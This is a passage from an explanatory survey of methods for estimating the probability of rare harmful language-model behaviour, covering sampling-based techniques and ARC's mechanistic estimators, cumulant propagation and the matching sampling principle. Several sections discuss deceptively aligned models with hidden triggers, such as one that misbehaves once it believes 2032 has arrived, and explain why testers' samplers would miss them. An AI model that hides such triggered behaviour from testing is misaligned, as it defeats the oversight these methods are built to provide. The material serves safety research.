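When refusal is much more likely than compliance, the chance of complying is approximately e^(4 − 16α), so its logarithm is nearly linear in α. The chance is 8.3% at α = 0.4 and 1.8% at α = 0.5, both easy to measure. A line through the logarithms of these two values predicts a chance of 8.5 in a million for the original model, compared with the true value of 6.1 in a million.

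The linear prediction fails if the model has a second way of complying that the alteration doesn't affect. Suppose both models also comply in one answer in 10,000 for some unrelated reason. This adds almost nothing to the measured rates at α = 0.4 and 0.5, so the prediction barely changes. But the original model now complies about 106 times in a million, roughly 12 times as often as predicted. A rare failure with a separate cause is what a safety tester would most want to catch. Pernice and Aranguri say that they observed the linear relation empirically and that it may not hold in other settings.

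The figure of 30 comes from a test of how well the method ranks prompts. The researchers took harmful prompts with which the model never complied in 100 answers, and separated those with which it complied at least once in 100,000 answers from the rest. They then measured the chance that a method would score a random prompt from the first group above one from the second. Their method matched naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave this measure unchanged, so the result doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate.

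The method also beat importance sampling in this test. However, Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples directly from the altered model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to stabilize the weights. Importance sampling might have done better with those techniques.

### Working toward the event in steps

Other researchers steer sampling with a score that rises gradually as completions get closer to the rare event. Dorman and Gillman do this with a technique from physics. They cut a completion at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors extreme scores. They vary how strongly the rule favors those scores, then combine the samples to recover the original probabilities.

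Their model, TinyStories-8M, has only about eight million parameters, so it is not full-size. It writes children's stories, and the rare event is a story that is very hard to read. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. Estimates in the far tail still changed a lot when they ran the process for twice as long, so they trust those only to the right order of magnitude.

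The basic method needs only completions and a score that changes smoothly. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which do not easily reach isolated kinds of answer.

Liu and colleagues take the guiding score from the model's hidden layers. In one set of tests, their average estimates ranged from about 5 to 13 in 100,000 depending on the layer and settings, and the stated uncertainty was often larger than the estimate.

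In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) randomize the prompt instead of the answer. They generate prompts from random numbers, using a separate model's token list, and have the tested model answer without randomness. They look for extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They apply multilevel splitting to the prompts, with the length or repetitiveness of the answer as the score. This works for length because length varies by degree, so a prompt that leads to a fairly long answer is a useful step toward one that leads to a huge answer.

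Eshra and colleagues ran the method on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. It only requires sending prompts and reading answers. But the probabilities apply to artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

### Access, realism and rarity

| Method | What is random | Event | Access | Where the behavior must show up |
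|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries and answers | A query far worse than those tested | Token probabilities, or many sampled answers | As a measurable probability on test queries |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed request | A harmful answer | Weights | In the altered model |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Any yes/no property, in practice mostly rare tokens | Weights and gradients | In the retrained copy |
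| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers to a fixed request | Complying with it | Logits of two models | In blends of the two models |
| Dorman and Gillman | Completions of a fixed prompt | An extreme score | Completions | In later samples |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | A very long or repetitive answer | Prompts and answers | In later samples |

None of these methods has yet been tested on harm that is both realistic and extremely rare in a way that anyone could check. The lowest brute-force rate that Angell and colleagues could use, one in 10,000, is ten times higher than the most probable target in the small-transformer benchmark. Pernice and Aranguri had 100,000 answers per prompt, which is only enough to reach about the upper end of the benchmark's range. Yang and colleagues reach one in a billion, but mostly by returning to single-token outputs.

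Ground truth is hard to measure on full-size models mainly because it takes so much computation. The benchmark's ground truth took 4.3 billion runs of a small model, each generating one token. Repeating that on a large model with 200-token answers would mean generating nearly a trillion tokens for each prompt, and a judge would have to read every answer. The judge's errors would also dominate at such low rates, since even one false alarm in a million would be a thousand times a true rate of one in a billion.

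These experiments also make the distinction between white-box and black-box methods less clear. Angell and colleagues change activations and Liu and colleagues read them, so both use the model's internals. But they do so to produce bad answers more efficiently, and they still need those answers to estimate a rate. The white-box methods that Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund would give a probability without first obtaining a bad answer. QLD and GA-AMLS can do that for a single token, but not yet for a whole answer.

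Better sampling methods also raise the standard that activation extrapolation has to meet. A developer with access to the weights can already measure some harmful behaviors about ten times more efficiently than with naive sampling, and can read the harmful answers afterwards. To be useful, an estimator that returns only a number would have to work in cases where these sampling methods don't.

### A trigger that nobody finds

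Hilton imagines one such case, a model that behaves well until it concludes that 2032 has arrived. It almost never misbehaves on an ordinary request, so Angell and colleagues would report a very low rate, which could be exactly right for that request. Pernice and Aranguri's estimate would also apply only to the request they tested, however well the line fitted.

Altering the model might accidentally trigger the hidden behavior. Reweighting would then give the resulting answer almost no weight, because the original model hardly ever gives that answer to that request. Testers could look at the altered model's answers directly, but harmful answers would be weak evidence of a hidden plan, because weakening a harmless model's refusals also makes it give harmful answers.

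Varying the queries helps only if some of them come close to the trigger. Suppose one query in a million contains the trigger, and the model always misbehaves on those queries. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one. The ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary queries, and the line that Jones and colleagues fit to them will describe how ordinary queries vary. A billion queries in use would include about 1,000 with the trigger, and the line would not predict the misbehavior they cause, even without any shift between testing and use.

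The method of Eshra and colleagues would fail because a partial trigger doesn't change the answer, which is also why splitting fails on an exact password. Their random strings of tokens are also very unlikely to contain a convincing newspaper from 2032.

A more ambitious approach would have the sampler search over prompts as well as answers. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating users with another model, and testers could also alter that model to write more of the prompts that lead to harm. But if testers base the alteration on failures they already know about, the model will write more prompts that lead to those failures, and prompts about 2032 may become even rarer in the sample. Yang and colleagues warn of the same problem with answers. When a sampler misses an entire way for the event to happen, the weights on the answers it does find can still look even and stable, so the standard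 check for a bad estimate may not detect the gap.

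## Heuristic arguments and results on random networks

To estimate how likely a behavior is without ever producing it, an algorithm has to work from the model's structure. Mathematicians often make estimates like this about questions they can't settle by proof. They calculate what the answer would be if nothing unexpected were going on, and correct the calculation when somebody finds something unexpected. ARC has been trying since 2022 to turn this habit into algorithms for neural networks. Its main result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who built the small-transformer benchmark with Hilton.)

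### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the main step in such calculations. If you know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, you guess that

Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] · Pr[B]

and revise the guess if someone points out a connection.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over all x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

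But the two events are related. Every prime except 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for a random number, and the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The same reasoning applies to 5, 7 and every larger prime:

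| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin primes below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Both numbers are odd | 12,500 |
| Also division by 3 | 9,370 |
| Also division by 5 | 8,780 |
| Also division by 7 | 8,540 |
| Division by all primes | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is off by about 1%. Nobody has proved that the list of connections is complete, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

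The first row of the table would be the same for pairs of consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues use this case to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, as when they expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 and there are four. The other is the possibility that someone will notice a connection the calculation left out, which the calculated probabilities don't include. Until someone notices that x or x + 1 must be even, the method gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime.

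Their largest revision concerns the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Presuming independence, they expect about one solution in positive whole numbers with a and b up to 100, about three up to a million, and infinitely many in all. A search up to a million finds none, which would have only a 5% chance if solutions were independent. They are not independent, because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so the absence of small solutions rules out any solution and lowers the probability of one from 1 to 0.

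A correct revision to an estimate can also leave most of the error. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. Each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes must contain every digit once, and if these 27 conditions are independent, the expected number of valid grids is 0.00003. Counting the ways to fill the boxes exactly, and assuming independence only for the rows and columns, raises the estimate to 15,218. This is several hundred million times the first estimate, but still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, since the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

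The presumption seems to work far more often than this in number theory. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal rules to stop them from finding arguments for whatever they already believed. Number theorists have also had centuries to notice the important connections, far longer than anyone has studied a particular neural network.

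### Neither a proof nor a sample average

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, can't establish a claim until it receives a valid proof. Suppose the first argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only if 30 conditions hold, each true for half of all inputs. The estimated fraction of inputs for which the circuit outputs 1 should be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If a second argument shows that two of the conditions almost always agree, the estimate should double.

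They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, it should accept proofs, and it should ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also notes that little earlier work had tried to formalize the rules of heuristic arguments, although mathematicians and physicists had long used them on subjects from Fermat's last theorem to Conway's Game of Life.

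Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse, so Christiano and colleagues don't require every new argument to improve it. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who chose arguments selectively could therefore make an estimate less accurate without saying anything false.

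One more sample can also move a sample average away from the truth, but with random sampling nobody chooses which samples are drawn. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, this is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because there is no connection to overlook. They still want the heuristic estimate because sampling doesn't show why the circuit outputs 1 and can't measure very rare events.

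Gabriel Wu describes the difference as one between deduction, which works from the structure of an expression, and induction, which generalizes from examples. He presents QLD, which recombines halves of activations, as an early application of the presumption of independence to language models. QLD is only partly deductive, because it gets the halves from samples.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

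The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimator mechanistic if it works by deduction, but has no formal definition of the term. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview of its work, gives the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator must not rely on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Under this rule, a low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to assume a low average error. The same applies inside the network, where two neurons being active together on 100 samples is no reason to assume that they are correlated in general.

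The overview illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ. For a whole number i, λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose someone evaluates λ at 1,000 random numbers and the values add up to 20. The sampling estimate is

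20/1,000 = 0.02.

A mechanistic estimator can presume instead that λ is +1 as often as −1, and that its value at one number tells you nothing about its value at another. The best guess for the sum of all the unexamined values is then zero, so the estimate is

20/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000002.

If the presumption is right, the true average typically differs from zero by about 3 in 100,000. The sampling estimate has a typical error of about 3 in 100, and would need around a billion evaluations to be as accurate as an initial guess of zero. But nobody has proved that the values behave independently (according to the overview, this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis). If they don't, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate.

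As the example shows, a mechanistic estimator may run the function on randomly chosen inputs, but it may not treat those inputs as representative. Its estimates can therefore seem unreasonable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a function of n bits for which a simple argument suggests an average of 0, but which outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, until it receives an explanation of why the function outputs 1. ARC believes that a short explanation would exist if the function always output 1.

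This tradeoff is a bad one for an ordinary function, because random samples are good evidence. ARC accepts it because a deceptively aligned model deliberately behaves differently in tests than it would elsewhere. An estimator that never generalizes from tests can't be misled in that way, though it can still be wrong if it fails to account for a connection in the weights.

### The matching sampling principle

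The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about how good mechanistic estimators can be. In its average-case form, the conjecture is that for every architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

The Alignment Research Center also states a stronger version for every possible setting of the weights. Split the input into a context c and a remainder x. For any architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for any weights θ there should be an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

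- G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, or less;
- the average squared error of G over random contexts is no larger than the error from 1/ε² random samples, or in symbols

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];

- G is mechanistic.

The principle would be trivial without the context, because π could contain the answer. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, π is far too short to list an answer for each, so it has to describe something general about the network.

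Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply that researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. Nobody can prove the principle in general because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so ARC tests it on one kind of computation at a time. Hilton has suggested that the principle could itself provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which an explanation is good if it allows estimates that compete with sampling.

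ARC adopted the goal in 2025 because it had been looking for mechanistic estimates of mathematical quantities in general, without a benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. Sampling provides that benchmark, and researchers can compare a method with it by experiment or by proof. The quantity being estimated could be the probability of a catastrophe.

The principle requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, because some computations contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends on only the first ten. There are 1,024 settings of those ten bits, and the output for each one is in effect a coin flip. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half of the settings and guess 50/50 for the others. Its squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement.

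For rare events, though, it is very easy to match sampling's squared error. A forum post, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, points out that a guess of zero has a tiny squared error when an event almost never happens. If an event has probability p, the squared error of N samples is about p/N and that of always answering zero is p², so zero has the smaller error whenever p is below 1/N. For a one-in-a-billion event and 65,536 samples, it is about 15,000 times smaller. An estimator could therefore meet the error condition for every event too rare to sample by always answering zero, but it would be useless for telling a safe model from a dangerous one. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

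The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tested the principle on a geometric problem. The task is to estimate the share of all directions that lie within 90 degrees of every one of k randomly chosen directions in n-dimensional space. A random direction meets each condition with probability 1/2, so if the conditions were independent, the share would be 1/2ᵏ. But two chosen directions that are 60 degrees apart give 1/3 instead of 1/4. ARC's algorithm adds one condition at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the remaining region to track how the conditions overlap. ARC says the algorithm is competitive with sampling. It has since extended the approach to other problems that it can write as averages of random products.

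### One neuron

The advantage of deduction is easiest to see in a single neuron. Let the neuron's input Z follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its average output is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who doesn't know the formula could average the outputs for 100 random inputs. The output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and a standard deviation of 0.584. The standard error of the average is a tenth of that, 0.058, so a typical estimate falls between 0.34 and 0.46. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

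Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function such as ReLU to each sum. If the network's inputs are Gaussian, every weighted sum in the first layer is exactly Gaussian, so the formula, scaled to the sum's standard deviation, gives the exact average output of each neuron in that layer.

In the second layer the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian, because the ReLU outputs they add up are zero half the time and never negative. The central limit theorem makes a sum of many such outputs nearly Gaussian, but even a small departure from a Gaussian can greatly change the probability of extreme values. For example, if a neuron adds up 256 independent ReLU outputs with equal positive weights, the sum is slightly skewed to the right, though its histogram would look much like a bell curve. The sum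 is about one and a half times as likely as a Gaussian to exceed its mean by three standard deviations, and about five times as likely to exceed it by five.

### Carrying corrections from layer to layer

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships between neurons that can't be detected by looking at pairs. Cumulants from the third onward are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

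They also give the presumption of independence a more general form. For two neurons with activations X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is the covariance, a second-order cumulant. Setting it to zero gives the original presumption. An estimator that knows the covariances can keep them and set the third-order cumulants to zero instead, and so on up to the highest order it can afford.

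Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network:

1. Start with the inputs, whose averages are 0 and whose variances are 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step is exact. If the activations have averages μ and covariances Σ, the sums have averages Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W.
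3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials suited to the bell curve, and use the series to calculate the cumulants of the outputs. The approximation enters here, because the algorithm cuts off the series and ignores cumulants above a maximum order K.
4. Repeat to the last layer and report the averages.

With K = 2, this is the layer-by-layer Gaussian method that Xu described and considered flawed because it doesn't detect when two layers compute the same thing. Such repetition would be very unlikely in a network with independent random weights.

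Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 and judged it inadequate. On logical circuits, a version of it often gave impossible answers, such as probabilities below 0 or above 1. Wu and colleagues made two changes for wide networks. In these networks, the series in step 3 works well for pairs of different neurons, whose covariance is typically around 1/√n when each layer has n neurons. Later terms contain higher powers of the covariance, so at n = 256 each term is smaller than the last by a factor of roughly 16. The series works badly for a neuron paired with itself, because that covariance is the neuron's variance, which is around 1, and its powers don't shrink. The first change is to calculate these terms separately. The second is to track one extra number when K is odd, which summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order.

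Without these changes, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the discovery of these changes to the goal of beating sampling.

### The theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches or beats sampling under these conditions:

- The network is an MLP with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each of L hidden layers. L stays fixed as n grows.
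- Each weight is an independent random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice for a network about to be trained.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.
- The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs. The guarantee covers the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights.

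One run of the network takes about n² operations, because each layer multiplies by an n × n matrix. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the mean squared error down to ε². The costs, up to constant factors, are:

| Method | Operations for a mean squared error of ε² |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Factorized cumulant propagation | n/ε² |

The factorized version compresses the highest-order cumulants. There are n³ third-order cumulants, or about 17 million at n = 256, but the compressed form needs only about n² numbers. The guarantee in the last row requires ε² to be at most about 1/n², so it applies only to precise estimates. Both guarantees also assume that ε doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

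The error is averaged over weights, so some networks can get much worse estimates than others. At most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but an adversary who could choose the weights might choose one of those. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the error by eight, while sampling's error doesn't increase with depth. For any fixed depth, the algorithm beats sampling once the network is wide enough, but nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

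### How it performed

The experiments used ReLU networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues tried maximum orders K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting, and computed the ground truth from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. They compared methods by how many arithmetic operations each needed to reach the same mean squared error.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers they were around 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight they were less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. They did poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes increased the error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly over the input space, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results with GELU and tanh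 activations were similar to those with ReLU.

Operation counts make the new method look somewhat more efficient than its current code is. The code repeats calculations that a better program could skip, and Wu and colleagues leave these out of the count. The code also spends most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which they haven't optimized. Measured in seconds, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but according to the Alignment Research Center's post on the paper, it was often slower. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

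### Rare events in random networks

To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is therefore the probability that the input to this function exceeds 3. They tested 205 random networks of width 256, each with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold function, and grouped them by true probability. The factorized algorithm with K = 3 used about as many operations as 5,695 samples.

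With that budget, sampling becomes worse than answering zero at probabilities below about 1.8 in 10,000. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 in a million, the new algorithm had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would need more than six million runs, about 1,100 times the budget, to get the error that low. The algorithm was more accurate than every alternative until the probability fell to around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the limit for sampling. For still rarer events, it did no better than answering zero.

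Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of extrapolating from samples. One measured the average and variance of the threshold's input and assumed a bell curve, much like the Gaussian baseline in the small-transformer benchmark. The other also measured the third cumulant. For events too rare to count, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. cumulant propagation;
2. extrapolation from three sampled cumulants;
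3. extrapolation from a bell curve;
4. always answering zero;
5. naive sampling.

Calculating the bell curve's average and variance from the weights, instead of measuring them, made little difference to its accuracy. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Part of the gain therefore came from including the third cumulant, which a sampler can do too, and part from calculating it more accurately than 5,695 samples allow.

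These results are the clearest evidence so far that an estimator working from a network's weights can do what sampling can't, but they cover only one class of networks, which are untrained and have no practical use. The rare event in these networks is an unusually large sum of many small contributions, so one can infer a lot about the tail from the distribution's shape near its center. A language model that changes its behavior on a particular date is very different, because its ordinary activations contain little sign of what it will do after that date. The Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights, and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

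### Training on an estimate

A mechanistic estimate varies smoothly with the weights, so developers could use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Gradient descent on the estimated error worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest this may be because the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training changes them. Another possible reason is that sampling errors in ordinary training vary from step to step and partly cancel, whereas a mechanistic estimate has a bias that doesn't average out.

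In 2025, Gabriel Wu had some success with this kind of training on a task where ordinary training is at a disadvantage. He used small recurrent networks, which read a list of numbers one at a time and update a few hidden units after each. Their task was to report the position of the second-largest number. For 0.2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.8, the right answer is the fourth position. The numbers came from a standard Gaussian, and the networks were too small to get every list right. One example network has four inputs, three hidden units and 24 weights.

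The aim was to make the networks as accurate as possible, but gradient descent can't improve accuracy directly from samples. The network is either right or wrong on any one list, and a tiny change in its weights almost never changes that, so the gradient is zero. Developers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which scores a network by the probability it assigns to the right answer, but the weights with the best score aren't always the most accurate.

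Wu's alternative, Gaussian mixture half-space pruning, estimates accuracy over all possible lists at once. He calls it a deduction-projection estimator. Such estimators follow a distribution through a computation and, after each step, replace it with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions, in this case mixtures of Gaussians. The estimated accuracy changes gradually as the weights change, so gradient descent can use it.

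Networks trained this way were often more accurate than networks trained only on cross-entropy, although some sampling-based methods did better. Wu considers this the first compelling example of a deductive estimator beating a standard machine-learning technique. Unlike the random MLPs, these networks had learned a task. But the estimator relies on special features of that task, notably that the inputs divide into a manageable number of regions with flat boundaries, and the correct answer is the same throughout each region. The estimator also estimated accuracy, which is easy to measure by sampling, and its advantage came from the gradient.

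## Whether the theory extends to trained networks

Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks because it can safely ignore most of the relationships between neurons. When the weights are independent random numbers, the cumulants that link many neurons at once are tiny, but training can make them large. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks at initialization, so it wouldn't work well throughout training.

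Suppose training produces three neurons, A, B and C, that each output +1 or −1 equally often, and C always equals A times B. Any two of them are independent, so every covariance is zero. An estimator that tracks only averages and covariances gives a 1/8 chance that all three are +1. The true chance is 1/4, because C is +1 whenever A and B both are. If a failure requires 30 independent groups like this to be all +1, its true probability is 2⁻⁶⁰, about a billion times the estimate of 2⁻⁹⁰.

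Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example, but training could create the same kind of dependence among ten neurons. The basic algorithm needs around nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer to track cumulants up to order K. For 256 neurons and K = 10, that is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Telling the estimator about structure

ARC therefore wants to give the estimator information about what training has built. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview describes the plan for a trained model in four steps:

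1. Watch the training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice, which the estimator receives along with the weights.
3. Use the estimator and a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

Xu's formula with 100 clauses shows how advice could help. Suppose the advice is that every clause contains the condition "x₁ is true", the one fact that the random estimate missed. The estimator can then split the inputs into two halves. If x₁ is true, the formula always holds. If x₁ is false, each clause has two conditions left and holds with probability 3/4, so all 100 hold with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. The estimate rises from 1.6 in a million to 1/2.

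The formula was very unusual among all formulas but may be typical of those with x₁ in every clause. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network similarly, as a structured part that training selected plus a random remainder.

The plan relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a computation does something that would be very unlikely according to a simple heuristic calculation, there is a structural reason. For example, a reversible circuit on four bits rearranges the 16 possible strings, and there are about 21 trillion ways to do that. If a circuit leaves every string unchanged, one should expect a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes its first.

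In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi states the version of the principle that ARC needs, which also requires the explanation to be not much longer than the statement it explains. He finds this dubious even in pure mathematics. ARC's researchers found short explanations for most of the famous theorems and conjectures they looked at, but not for the Hadamard conjecture. According to this conjecture, for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. ARC must therefore believe either that it is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it, which Matolcsi calls awkward for the foundation of an alignment agenda. The principle might still hold for neural networks, because their structure comes from a known process.

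ARC hasn't settled what form advice should take, but its best guess is some kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all the weights of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. But running that program means repeating the training, so it isn't much use as an explanation. The overview suggests a series of programs instead, each longer than the last but faster to run.

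The overview, which represents its author's views and not those of all of ARC, calls many of these ideas half-baked. It attributes this to the lack of "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It says good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

### Structure that finished weights can hide

A short explanation may exist but be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally long programs with the same behavior was the original. ARC concedes in its overview that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, standard analysis of the weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

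This is why ARC wants to watch the training. Someone who sees a program before it is obfuscated doesn't need to unscramble it. Ordinary training isn't a deliberate attempt to hide anything, so trained networks may be far easier to read than obfuscated programs. But ARC wants a method that works even if they aren't.

Having to watch a model's training is also a practical burden. Matolcsi asks what ARC would do if a company were still building on a years-old base model. He thinks ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Anyone who downloads a model's weights without a record of its training would have the same problem.

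### Inputs known only from examples

ARC's successful estimates are for inputs that follow a known formula, such as independent Gaussians, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Matolcsi thinks this is where the agenda is most likely to fail.

Matolcsi's example is GPT-2, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American politics, so nobody can derive it from the network's weights. An explanation has to include the pairing as a brute fact about the data, which he calls an empirical regularity. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation might also include "the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to", which would make it useless for finding deception.

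According to a 2026 reply to his post, probably by Christiano, ARC has since found a clearer way to separate what it tries to explain from what it takes as given. It now wants to explain everything the network computes and take as given only facts about the source of the inputs. It also prefers the facts it takes as given to be simple. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters, while "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

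ARC is willing to learn facts about the data by sampling, even though it refuses to trust samples of a model's behavior. According to its overview, the only way to find out how often people ask for homework help is to measure it. The justification is that training has optimized the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has optimized the world to do so. This argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, because the people who write them do optimize what they type.

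The overview describes a simple case in which an estimator learns about the inputs from samples, then calculates the probability of a rare event. Suppose an input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0, the estimator doesn't know the average, and the rare event is x > 4. The true probability is about 3 in 100,000, so 1,000 samples will probably contain no such event. But they give the average to within about 0.03, and the probability calculated from that average is accurate to within about 13%. Counting events would take about 1.8 million samples to be as accurate.

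That gain depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. ARC would need something similar for ordinary text, perhaps a generative model whose parameters it could fit to examples. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on this problem, though it now sees a series of well-defined technical questions in it. ARC has therefore outlined an answer to Matolcsi, but no experiment supports it. In the discussion of his post, an ARC researcher conceded that realistic alignment applications can't avoid the issue, because any realistic model learns from real data.

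### How much an explanation has to cover

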